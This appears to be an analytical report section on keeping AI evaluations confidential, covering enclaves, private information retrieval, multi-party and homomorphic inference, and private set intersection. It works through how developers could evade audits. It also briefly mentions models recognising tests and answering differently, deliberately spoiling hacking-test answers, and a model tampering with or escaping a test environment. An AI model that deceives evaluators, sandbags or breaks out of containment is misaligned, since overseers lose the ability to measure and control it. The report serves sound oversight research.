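Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a second run on the same model, using its own private questions meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. As in the first run, the institute could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

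Trask and colleagues give no scores, number of questions or running times for either run. They put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot. As in 2024, they found that people took up more of the effort than machines did. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

The published accounts all come from participants. AVERI and MLCommons issued their own posts, according to OpenMined, and people from both organisations and from Singapore's institute helped write the technical report. OpenMined also lists Google among its early supporters and funders. The report still describes several weaknesses in the pilot's security that greatly affect what Google could have seen.

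### When the developer also runs the cloud

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is more than the technical report can support. The statement is true of the full design if its assumptions hold, but three parts of the design were incomplete in the pilot, and AVERI had to rely on Google for each.

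The first gap was in the code that ran the model. Google's engineers would have had to rebuild it from functions in public libraries before the allowlist could cover it, and the team judged this too much work for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect some of the Google code that ran, or confirm that it used only listed functions. The team told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system, a Google product called Confidential Space. Google adds private signing keys during the build, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare the hashes. However, the source is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process.

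Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. In the full design, each side checks the chip manufacturer's signature itself, without relying on a central service.

| Part of the system | Protection in the full design | What AVERI had to rely on in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU | Manufacturers' signatures and encryption | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes | Outside validation of Google's build process, and Google's use of it for this copy |
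| Attestation | Each side checks it independently | Google's signing and verification services |
| Code that runs the model | Both sides read it, or the allowlist restricts it | Google's assurance about the parts nobody could check |

These gaps matter more because Google was both the developer and the cloud company. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together. If an independent company ran the cloud, the developer would need its help to reach the questions, whereas Google would not have needed outside help.

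If Google had wanted the questions, it could have run an altered operating system that copied them and had its verification service report that everything was normal. It could also have hidden the copying in the part of the model's code that AVERI couldn't read. Encrypted memory would not have prevented either attack, because the software inside an enclave has to read the questions to use them. The pilot's safeguards don't rule out these attacks, though AVERI might have noticed some forms of them, for example through unexpected network traffic. There is no sign that Google did any of this.

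The pilot still offers much better protection than an ordinary interface. Employees who can search the usual logs and engineers with server access shouldn't find any readable questions, and the training pipeline is much less likely to collect them by accident. Accidental leaks are still possible because commercial software often sends error reports and usage data back to its maker, and AVERI couldn't check all of Google's code for this. To copy the questions deliberately, Google would have had to tamper with its own security systems, which a company would find harder to explain than having logged them by accident.

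An inspector could close most of these gaps without waiting for new hardware. It could check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself, or ask an organisation it trusts to do so. Google could separate the signing keys from the rest of the build, so that outsiders could reproduce everything else. If the operating system blocked all network access for the developer's hidden code, the inspector would have less need to read that code. The pilot's model server exchanged data with the other software through a channel that works only within one machine, but that alone doesn't stop a program from opening another connection.

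Another option is to use a third company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial. The developer would then have to put its weights in that company's data centre, and the company may be a competitor. The enclave should protect the weights there, and a developer that trusts enclaves enough to offer them to inspectors has some reason to accept this arrangement.

Outside reviews can find mistakes that attestation can't, such as the setting that Trail of Bits found at Meta. In 2025, Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, a different sealed system that runs AI features for phones in the cloud. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall design followed by a detailed examination of selected parts. Such a review covers the software as it was at the time, so the inspector also has to confirm that the enclave is running the version the reviewers saw.

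Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that owns the data centre has the easiest access to that hardware.

### Models that need many machines

An H100 has enough memory for about 80 billion weights at one byte each, minus the space the model needs for its calculations. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues expect tests of the largest models to require groups of machines that form one protected system, which they name as their next step.

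Enclaves can already span several GPUs in one machine. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200s. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test on a platform sold by Tinfoil, which also published the article.

Using several machines adds places where secrets can leak. Every machine needs its own attestation, because a single unverified machine could read the part of the calculation that passes through it. The machines also have to encrypt what they send each other, but an operator can still see when they communicate and how much they send. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that these timings could reveal proprietary details of a model's design.

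The same signals might expose something about the test. Longer questions and answers take more time and produce more traffic. Some large models also send different kinds of text to different groups of weights, called experts, which may be on different machines. A developer that knows its model well and runs the network might be able to guess the subject of a question from the pattern of traffic. The inspector could make this harder by padding every question to the same length and mixing in irrelevant ones, but this would take more computing time. Nobody has tested how much a developer could learn this way in a double-blind evaluation.

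### Tests that need a probe

The 2026 pilot examined a model's answers, but inspectors increasingly want to measure what happens inside it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests of answers alone are becoming less reliable for behaviour such as deception, because models can now recognise some tests and respond differently. A probe might reveal a difference between what the model computes and what it writes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also stresses that understanding a model's internals is important for finding hidden risks.

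Developers have more to lose from this kind of access. Many steps in a neural network multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to give a list of outputs y = Wx. If the inspector can export x and y for enough pieces of text, it can put them side by side in two tables, X and Y, and calculate the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

An inspector could copy a layer with 5,000 inputs from 5,000 suitable examples, which a few thousand words of text could provide. Rounding would make the copy approximate, but the inspector would still have most of what the developer wanted to hide.

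The inspector should therefore apply the probe inside the enclave and export only its reading. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes combining an enclave with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals from inside the model without showing them the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits what they can take away. The proposal aims to let evaluators look for suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer failed to remove.

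Pour Demain's experiment tested whether probing inside an enclave is fast enough to be practical. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AISI that copies activations from each layer as a model runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this 33 to 38 percent slower, while it made ordinary use of a model about 5 to 7 percent slower. They give the 33 to 38 percent range for GLM-5.1, but their detailed results show 33.4 percent for that model, and the 38.3 percent figure appears to come from another model.

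The extra delay comes mostly from the connection between the processor and the GPU. A GPU carries out hundreds of operations to produce each token. Software normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The probing tool has to turn this recording off, because its code doesn't run during a replay. The processor must then send every instruction separately, and in an enclave it has to encrypt this traffic.

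| How the model ran | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sequence, no probing tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions, no probing tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions, with probing tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The last column understates how much probing slows the model, because each row compares a method inside the enclave with the same method outside it. Probing inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as ordinary use without an enclave. Most of that slowdown came from sending the instructions separately and would have occurred on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest the tool could keep the faster method for every layer it isn't measuring, though nobody has built this yet.

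A fivefold slowdown would be too much for a commercial service, but an inspector that runs a few thousand questions could probably accept it. The experiment used public weights, so it tested the system's speed, not whether a developer would trust it with a secret model.

### Conversations and tools

Some tests need more than one question and answer. In a test of whether a model can be talked into helping with an attack, for example, each question depends on the last answer. The inspector can write each question itself and send it through the encrypted connection, but this keeps the enclave open for longer. Alternatively, it can put a program in the enclave to hold the conversation. If that program is another language model, it takes up scarce memory and may belong to a third party whose weights also need protection.

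A test is harder to keep secret when the model uses tools. A model that searches the web during a test reveals part of the question to the search engine, and one that calls a service the developer runs outside the enclave may reveal it to the developer. Every tool therefore has to run inside the enclave. The inspector could include saved web pages or simulated computers for the model to attack. This would work for many tests of hacking skill, but not for one that depends on the live internet.

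Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make dangerous tests safer. They expect that if a model tampered with its weights, its test software or the barriers around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt at once. But the design they describe doesn't do this by itself, because it measures software as it loads. They warn elsewhere in the report that someone with access could change a program after the enclave has signed the hash. Stopping a model that tampers with a running test would take a separate monitor that keeps checking the software and a barrier that limits what the model can reach. Enclaves are mainly designed to keep outsiders from reading what is inside, and they are much less effective at keeping a program from getting out.

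## Asking a model questions without showing which answers count

An enclave protects test questions only if the chip and the software inside it are sound. Cryptographic protocols can hide parts of a test without special hardware, even though the developer runs the model on its own computers. The fastest of these protocols hides which of the developer's answers the inspector reads, but not the questions themselves.

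Godinot and colleagues built an audit around this idea and called it oblivious, because the developer stays unaware of the selection. They designed it for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, under a rule that limits the gap between two groups' approval rates. It works as follows:

1. The inspector and the developer agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it looks representative.
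2. The developer runs its model on every application and stores the answers. It sends the inspector a digest, which commits it to these answers.
3. The inspector picks, say, 400 applications at random and fetches the answers to them by private information retrieval, a protocol for reading an entry of a database without the database's holder learning which entry it was. The inspector can check the replies against the digest, so the developer can't switch to a different set of answers halfway through.
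4. The inspector calculates the gap from the 400 answers and compares it with the limit. It also looks at its control questions, whose true answers it already knows, for signs that the developer altered its answers.

### Reading one entry out of four

Suppose the database holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. The inspector wants the fourth, so it writes a list with a 1 in the fourth place and 0 everywhere else, called a one-hot vector. It encrypts each number separately and sends the four results to the developer. Each encryption includes fresh random numbers, so the three encrypted zeros look as different from one another as they do from the encrypted 1.

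The encryption scheme lets the developer add encrypted numbers and multiply them by ordinary ones without decrypting anything. The developer multiplies each encrypted number by its own answer for that place and adds up the products. Writing E(x) for an encryption of x, this gives

1·E(0) + 0·E(0) + 0·E(0) + 1·E(1) = E(1)

The inspector decrypts the result and reads a 1, the fourth answer. The developer can't decrypt it, and does the same arithmetic whichever entry the inspector wants. It has to include every entry in the sum, because it could leave one out only if it knew the inspector hadn't picked it.

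For a million answers, the inspector would have to send a million encrypted numbers. To avoid this, VeriSimplePIR, the protocol that Godinot and colleagues use, arranges the answers in a grid. The inspector sends a one-hot vector that picks a column, and finds its answer in the encrypted column it gets back. They report that one retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. With an 8-gigabyte database, a retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation before the first retrieval.

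A simpler way to keep the developer from learning which answers the inspector chose is for the developer to hand over all 2,000. The inspector could then measure the gap on the whole set, with no sampling error. Private information retrieval is therefore useful mainly to the developer, which may not want to release thousands of extra answers that could help someone copy its model. Godinot and colleagues write that the inspector learns only the answers it selected. The grid weakens this protection, because an inspector that receives a whole column can decrypt all of it. A developer that wants to protect the answers the inspector didn't select would need a stronger variant.

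### Two changed answers

The audit's benefit depends on how easily a developer could cheat without it. Suppose the developer knows the 400 applications, and half come from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. To hide a gap of 0.01, meaning one percentage point above the limit, the developer has to change only two answers. In general it needs at least

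(d − ε) × n_min

changes, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the rule allows and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. The developer gets the most from each change by making it in the smaller group.

Control questions are the inspector's means of catching these changes. If the developer alters m of n answers and the inspector has k control questions among them, the probability P of catching the developer follows the same formula as for random checks of training records:

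P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the developer fails to recognise a control question and so treats it like any other. With two of 400 answers changed, 20 control questions and q = 1, P is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent.

The formula treats every mismatch on a control question as a sign of tampering. The inspector therefore has to know how the developer's real model would answer, even when that answer is wrong. Labels from crowd workers can mislead the inspector. Godinot and colleagues tested one model, for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, that was right only 66 percent of the time. If an honest developer used that model, its answers would differ from the labels on about seven of 20 correctly labelled control questions. A better reference is the developer's public service, if the inspector can ask it the same questions from an account the developer doesn't recognise.

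### Why a larger set does not help by itself

Hiding which answers count forces the developer to spread its changes over the whole candidate set. With 2,000 applications, half from each group, closing a gap of 0.01 takes ten changes, compared with two for 400 applications. But the share of changed answers is the same, so an inspector using 20 control questions would still catch the developer about 10 percent of the time.

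Any improvement has to come from the uncertainty of the draw. The gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the whole set, so a developer that only just meets the limit on all 2,000 applications might fail on the 400 that the inspector reads. To pass with confidence, it has to reduce the gap further than the rule requires. Theorem 1 of the paper puts a number on this over-correction. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the developer to change

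m = (d − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

answers, rounded up. N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, d is now the gap in that set, and γ is the over-correction.

In the example, γ is 0.209 for a developer that wants a 95 percent chance of passing. The developer would change 220 answers, or 11 percent of the set, and an inspector using 20 control questions would catch it about 90 percent of the time. Nearly all of that improvement comes from γ.

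Godinot and colleagues present the theorem as a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but the proof shows only that 220 changes are enough. A developer might succeed with far fewer. The formula for γ comes from a worst-case inequality that holds for any approval rates, and actual samples vary less than it allows. If about half of each group gets a yes, the sampled gap has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and an over-correction of about 0.074 gives roughly a 95 percent chance of passing. The developer then changes 84 answers, and the inspector catches it 58 percent of the time, which is much better than 10 percent but well short of 90. An appendix tightens the bound by accounting for the sample being a sizeable part of the candidate set, but this lowers γ only from 0.209 to 0.187.

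The theorem does not apply when γ is larger than ε, because the developer would have to reduce the gap below zero. In this example, it would apply only if the rule allowed a gap of at least 21 percentage points. For a limit of 5 points and the same 95 percent confidence, the inspector would need to sample at least 3,506 people from the smaller group.

The uncertainty that makes cheating harder also affects honest developers. With a limit of 5 points and a sample of 400, a perfectly fair set of answers would fail about a quarter of the time. The inspector can avoid this by reading more answers, but results from a larger sample vary less, so a cheating developer needs less over-correction and is harder to catch. A secret threshold has a similar trade-off between deterring cheats and failing honest developers.

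### The experiments

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets, which cover credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech on Twitter. They trained a model on each and measured its gap for various groups, which gave seven settings. In each, the developer wants to hide half of its gap, and the inspector reads half of the candidate set. The results for three settings, with 50 control questions and q apparently set at 0.8, show how much they vary:

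| Setting | Answers changed if the selection is known | Answers changed if it is hidden | Chance of detection if known | Chance of detection if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

When the selection is hidden, the developer has to change about four times as many answers. A factor of two comes from the candidate set being twice as large as the sample, which does not affect detection. The share of answers changed therefore only doubles, for example from 2.8 to 5.6 percent in the reoffending setting.

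Even this doubling follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. They note that γ is larger than ε in some settings, and that in those settings they assume the developer removes its entire gap. By their figures, γ is larger in all seven settings. A developer that knows the selection removes half of its gap, and one that doesn't know the selection removes all of it, so the share of changed answers has to double. None of the seven settings meets the theorem's condition for a confident pass.

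A developer could also cheat with fewer changes than the table suggests. In the reoffending setting, the sampled gap has a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points. Changing about 94 answers would give the developer the 80 percent chance of passing that the researchers had in mind. By this estimate, hiding the selection only slightly raises the chance that fifty control questions would catch the cheating, from 68 percent to about 75 percent.

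The number of control questions matters at least as much. In the reoffending setting, an ordinary audit with 20 control questions catches the developer 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for an oblivious audit with 10. An inspector could therefore get about the same improvement by doubling the control questions in an ordinary audit, if it can ask that many.

The inspector can also place its control questions better. Detection was worst for hate speech because the smaller language group made up only 8 percent of the set. The developer would change answers in that group, and control questions spread evenly over the set would mostly miss the changes. Godinot and colleagues recommend samples that balance the groups, and the same reasoning applies to control questions. To remove a gap of 0.8 percentage points, the developer has to alter 0.8 percent of the answers in whichever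 group it chooses. If the inspector put 25 of its 50 control questions in each group, it would catch the developer about 15 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

An oblivious audit with no control questions (k = 0) has no chance of catching a developer who alters answers (P = 0). Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had proved that a developer who knows which answers the inspector finds believable can always pass. Godinot and colleagues offer their protocol as a way to depend less on the inspector's private knowledge, but it still requires the inspector to know some true answers that the developer can't pick out.

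### What the developer can still do

The developer sees all the candidate questions, so it can clean up its answers to them without changing its model, much as Meta cleaned up the results of popular searches in Japan. If the questions don't resemble the cases the model handles in normal use, a pass is weak evidence about those cases.

The digest prevents the developer from changing its answers later, but it doesn't establish which model produced them. The developer could prepare the answers with a fairer model, or by hand, and keep giving its customers the old model. The inspector can link the answers to the model customers use only through control questions that the inspector has checked against the public service.

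The protocol is also a poor choice for questions that are hard to replace, because the developer sees 2,000 questions instead of the 400 it would see in an ordinary audit. This matters little for loan applications, which the inspector can take from a large public dataset, but a collection of secret questions about cyberattacks would lose its value much faster.

Godinot and colleagues prove their main results for one measure, the gap in approval rates, and for models that answer yes or no. An appendix extends the results to equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who should get a yes. The researchers argue that the method works for any measure with a known limit on how much changing one answer can affect it.

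The share of right answers on a hacking test is one such measure, though they don't discuss it. A developer that wants to lower its model's score by ten percentage points has to spoil ten percent of the answers, whether or not it knows which ones count. With twenty control questions that the developer couldn't recognise, the inspector would catch this 88 percent of the time. But the inspector would have to know in advance which questions the real model can solve, which is what the test is meant to find out.

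### Hiding the questions themselves

Private information retrieval hides only which answers the inspector selects. To hide the questions from the developer without an enclave, the inspector needs a way to run the model on them while keeping them unreadable to the developer. One way is secure multi-party computation, in which parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

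Many versions of this technique split each secret number into random-looking shares. For example, if arithmetic keeps only the last two digits of every result, the inspector can split 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and so become 7. The inspector keeps one share and sends the other to the developer, which learns nothing from that share alone. To multiply the secret by 3, each side multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 56 and 65. These add up to 121, which becomes 21, the right answer.

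This is quick if both sides know the 3. When the model's weights are also secret, both sides hold shares of those as well. For each multiplication, the two sides must then exchange messages and use some random numbers prepared in advance. Steps that involve comparisons take even more messages, and a language model performs a great many multiplications and comparisons.

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) used this method to run private tests. The developer's machine held the model, the inspector's held the questions, and a fast network connected them. Llama-2-7B took 12.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 seconds either without protection or in an enclave. At that rate, a test of 5,153 questions takes about 18 hours instead of five minutes. The two machines exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes over the whole test, or 39 per question. An ordinary 100-megabit connection would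 need 51 minutes to transfer the data for one question.

The preparation can be even larger. Das, Azad and Saxena point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) that the published times for SIGMA, the protocol Rajore and colleagues used, leave out the preparation. For models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the preparation requires 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys per query.

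*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a newer system that runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24 percent smaller. But the paper treats the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise. The system also relies on two servers whose operators don't share what they see, so the developer couldn't run both in an inspection.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages between inspector and developer. The inspector encrypts its question, the developer runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the inspector decrypts the result. Encrypted numbers can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the developer has to refresh them, which is slow. Private information retrieval needs only one round of multiplication, but a language model needs many in succession.

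Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a model with 8 billion weights this way on a single GPU. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, wrote software that splits this work among several GPUs. Both measured how long the model takes to read an encrypted text of 128 tokens. *Cachemir* (2026) gives a time for writing, which the model does one token at a time.

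| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajore and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, one test question | Two machines with one H100 each | 12.3 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B, writing one token | GPU | 97 s |

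These times are only a rough guide to which system is faster. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for using language models and related models privately. Of the 1,891 possible pairs, they found only one whose published results they could compare directly. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they protected, what their reported running times included, or how much they simplified the model.

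The format of the test greatly affects how long it takes. A multiple-choice question needs an answer of only one token, so the model has little to do beyond reading the question. At 25 seconds each, 400 such questions would take just under three hours on eight H100s. If each answer were 200 tokens long, writing all 400 at the speed reported in *Cachemir* would take 89 days.

Leading models are much larger than the ones in these experiments. Das and colleagues find that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record that hasn't changed since 2024. They project that a model with 70 billion weights would take between two minutes and four hours per token, depending on the method. The two-minute figure again leaves out the preparation. An inspector could use these methods today to ask a small model short questions, but not to hold a long conversation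 with a leading one.

They also protect the developer's model less completely than an enclave would. In Fan and colleagues' system, the inspector's computer converts the question into the model's internal numbers before encrypting them, so it needs a copy of the conversion table, which is part of the model. Fan and colleagues treat all the weights as public. Rajore and colleagues assume that both sides know the model's design, but not its weights.

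A more serious problem for inspections is that 55 of the 62 systems assume that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from it. A developer that wants to pass could break the protocol by loading a better-behaved model for the inspection. The inspector would then receive properly encrypted answers from the wrong model.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead commit to its model and prove that every encrypted answer came from it. The inspector would then no longer need a shared candidate set, but they consider this too demanding for now because the proof would add to a computation that is already slow. As with an enclave, the inspector would also have to confirm that customers get the same model, for instance by sending the public service a few questions that don't need to stay secret and comparing the answers.

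## Checking training data against a list the developer cannot read

An inspector that enforces a ban on certain documents needs to know whether any of them are in the developer's training data. Neither side wants to show the other its documents. The developer's data may be personal or legally risky to share, and a developer that read the inspector's list would know what to delete or reword.

The list can also be dangerous in itself, because a collection of the papers most useful for making a virus more infectious would save an attacker much of the work of finding them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that leaked evaluation material on subjects such as cybersecurity could have large-scale consequences for national security, and leaking this kind of list would carry the same risk.

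Sending the developer only the hashes of the listed documents wouldn't protect the list. The developer could hash every document in its own collection and in any public archive, then see which hashes matched.

### Matching with two keys

Private set intersection is a protocol that finds the items two parties' lists share without revealing the other items. A common version is based on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a 1976 method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Both work because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

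This small example keeps only the remainder after dividing every result by 23. The developer and the inspector have the same document, and a public hash function turns it into the number 4.

1. The developer picks a secret key, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to the inspector.
2. The inspector picks a secret key, 5, and computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to the developer.
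3. The inspector raises the developer's 18 to the power 5 and gets 3.
4. The developer raises the inspector's 12 to the power 3, also gets 3, and sends this back.
5. The inspector sees that both doubly blinded values are 3, so the document is on both lists.

Suppose the developer has another document, which hashes to 9. It sends 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16, and the inspector turns this into 6. Nothing on the inspector's list becomes 6, so the inspector learns only that the developer has a document that isn't on the list.

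With numbers this small, either side could find the other's key by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol that uses a standard elliptic curve with about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

Only the inspector learns whether there was a match, because the developer never sees the doubly blinded versions of its own documents. The inspector learns which listed documents matched if the developer returns the inspector's values in their original order, but only how many matched if the developer shuffles them first.

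Some information still leaks. Each side learns the length of the other's list, but can't tell real entries from random padding. The same document always gives the same blinded value, so the inspector can see how often the developer's data repeats a document unless the developer removes duplicates first. An inspector can also test a guess about the developer's data by putting the guessed document on its list, so the developer has a reason to insist on a maximum length for that list. The result can also leak the inspector's list. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that someone who learns the result could add test items to their own data and see whether it changes.

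Exact matching needs little enough computation and storage to be practical for the data behind a large language model. A dataset of 15 billion documents, at 1,000 tokens each, contains about 15 trillion tokens. If blinding one document takes a tenth of a millisecond on one processor core, a single core could blind them all in about 17 days. At 32 bytes each, the blinded values would fill about 480 gigabytes. It is harder to make sure that the developer supplies the right data and to recognise edited documents.

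### Tying the check to the training run

The protocol compares only what the two sides put into it, so a developer could remove its hazardous documents, run the protocol on the rest and still train on everything. Bhowmick and colleagues, who designed their protocol to check people's photos, did not try to prevent users from leaving out photos, because a dishonest user can always hide some data. An AI inspector can't accept this gap, because leaving out documents is the most obvious way for a developer to cheat.

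Keeping the list secret helps a little, because the developer doesn't know exactly which documents to leave out of the check. But it can probably guess what sort of documents a list of hazardous material would include. The inspector can also add controls to the list, which are harmless documents it knows are in the training data. The developer can't tell these from the banned documents, so if it uses the wrong key or returns random numbers, the controls will fail to match. If it leaves out only its virology papers, the controls will still match and the inspector won't detect the omission from them.

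The check therefore has to start from the developer's commitment to its training data. The inspector needs proof that the developer correctly calculated a blinded value for every committed document. Random checks are too weak to provide it. If the developer left out 1,000 of 15 billion documents, a million random checks would have only about a 6 percent chance of finding any of them.

The inspector also needs fingerprints of the text that enters the model, rather than of the files on disk, because the developer could store a banned document in scrambled form and unscramble it during training. Liu and Sharma's system already fingerprints each batch as training uses it, and one of its hashes lets others check whether a particular fragment was in the data. But the system can catch a trainer who falsely claims to have left a text out only if the verifier can access both the model and the training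 data, in which case the verifier could search the data directly.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for audits that use secure multi-party computation. The parties might alter their data between training and the audit, deliberately or by accident. In the researchers' system, Arc, customers receive a receipt with each of the model's answers. The receipt refers to the exact model and training data, and a later audit checks everyone's inputs against it. Their method of checking is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

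Even a perfect commitment leaves the developer free to choose what it commits to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack on a system for proving that a model was trained with a standard privacy technique. The proof covers the training procedure, but the provider picks the data and can forge it, for instance by duplicating records. A possible remedy is for each person in the dataset to sign their own record with a separate key. A developer facing a list of banned documents can more simply rewrite them before it commits.

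### Edited copies

An exact match fails if one character of a document has changed. Copies can differ by accident, such as when a program that collects web pages drops the footnotes. Both sides can remove trivial differences by standardising capitals, spacing and punctuation before hashing. To catch copies with larger edits, they can hash short overlapping passages instead of whole documents.

The sentence "the courier left the sealed box beside the north gate at dawn" contains eight overlapping five-word passages. Changing "sealed" to "wooden" alters five of them, so three still match. Shorter passages survive more edits, but they also match common phrases in unrelated documents. Longer passages seldom match by chance, but a developer can break them with fewer changes.

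Hashing passages also takes much more work. Hashing a passage starting at every token of the 15-trillion-token dataset would produce 1,000 times as many values to blind, or about 480 terabytes. Both sides can reduce this by keeping only hashes in an agreed range, perhaps one in a hundred, but a developer that knows the range could edit passages until their hashes fell outside it.

Fuzzy private set intersection builds this tolerance into the protocol, so that two items match if their fingerprints are close enough. Cryptographers are still trying to make it faster, for example in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026).

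None of these methods will detect a thoroughly rewritten document, and language models can easily paraphrase or translate documents in bulk. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) observes that standard private set intersection can find exact or close copies but can't match documents by meaning. The paper proposes having a trusted AI model compare the private documents and reveal only what the parties have agreed to share.

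The more edits a comparison allows, the more harmless documents it flags. An error rate of one in a million would produce 15,000 false matches in a dataset of 15 billion documents, and the inspector can't tell them from real matches without reading some of the developer's data.

### Apple's 2021 proposal

Apple faced the same conflict when it designed a system to detect child sexual abuse images, which it announced in August 2021. The system would have checked photos that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, against a list of known images. Apple wanted to keep the list secret from users without learning anything about their other photos.

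Apple's system used a fuzzy fingerprint called NeuralHash. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), NeuralHash would give visually similar images the same number, even if someone had slightly cropped a picture, resized it or removed its colour. Each phone would carry a blinded copy of the list. With every uploaded photo, the phone would send a locked "voucher" containing a small version of the image. Apple could open the voucher only if the photo matched one on the list.

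The same small numbers show how the lock works. Suppose Apple's secret key is 5 and a listed image has the hash 4. Every phone receives 12, which is the blinded form of 4, and 9, which is 2⁵ with the same remainder rule. For a photo with hash h, the phone picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and computes

Q = h³ × 2²

S = 12³ × 9²

The phone locks the voucher with S and sends Q to Apple, which computes Q⁵. If h is 4, then Q is 3, and both S and Q⁵ are 13, so the voucher opens. If h is 9, then Q is 18 and Q⁵ is 3, so the voucher stays locked. The phone does the same work either way and gets no information about whether the photo matched. In the full design, the photo's hash also determines which two places on the list the phone uses, so it doesn't have to go through every entry.

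An AI inspector could use this arrangement. The developer would supply a locked copy of every document, and the inspector could open only those that matched and discard the false matches.

Apple added a second lock, which required about 30 matches. The key to this lock was split into shares, with one in each matching voucher, and too few shares would reveal nothing about it. Phones would also send some fake matches, so Apple couldn't count the real ones below the threshold.

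In a security review of the design, Apple (2021) reported three false matches among 100 million ordinary photos. It chose the threshold by assuming a much higher rate, one in a million. At that rate, a library of five million photos would have five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion if errors were independent. If an account crossed the threshold, Apple would check the matching images again with a different fingerprint, and its staff would look at them before reporting anyone.

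The same threshold would be useless for a large training dataset. Even at the lower rate Apple measured, 15 billion documents would produce about 450 false matches. An inspector that wanted to avoid accusing honest developers would have to set the threshold at around 550, and a developer that trained on 50 listed documents would then pass about 99 percent of the time. Error rates for text may be quite different from those for photos. A better approach would be to set a threshold within each listed document, such as 20 matching passages. The inspector could also open and read all 450 matches in a protected setting.

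Apple also had to reassure people about what was on the list, which it couldn't inspect because US law did not allow it to hold the images. It planned to include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations operating under at least two different governments had supplied independently. It would publish a root hash of the blinded list, which users could compare with the one on their phone to confirm that they had the same list as everyone else. An outside auditor could check that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly, without seeing the images or their original fingerprints.

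AI inspectors from rival states could build a joint list in the same way, so that neither could secretly search for the other's trade secrets. But the joint list would omit any hazardous document that only one side knew about.

### The objections and the withdrawal

In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas attested that the system's cryptography combined well-established and well-tested techniques. Critics were more concerned about who would control the system and what else it might search for.

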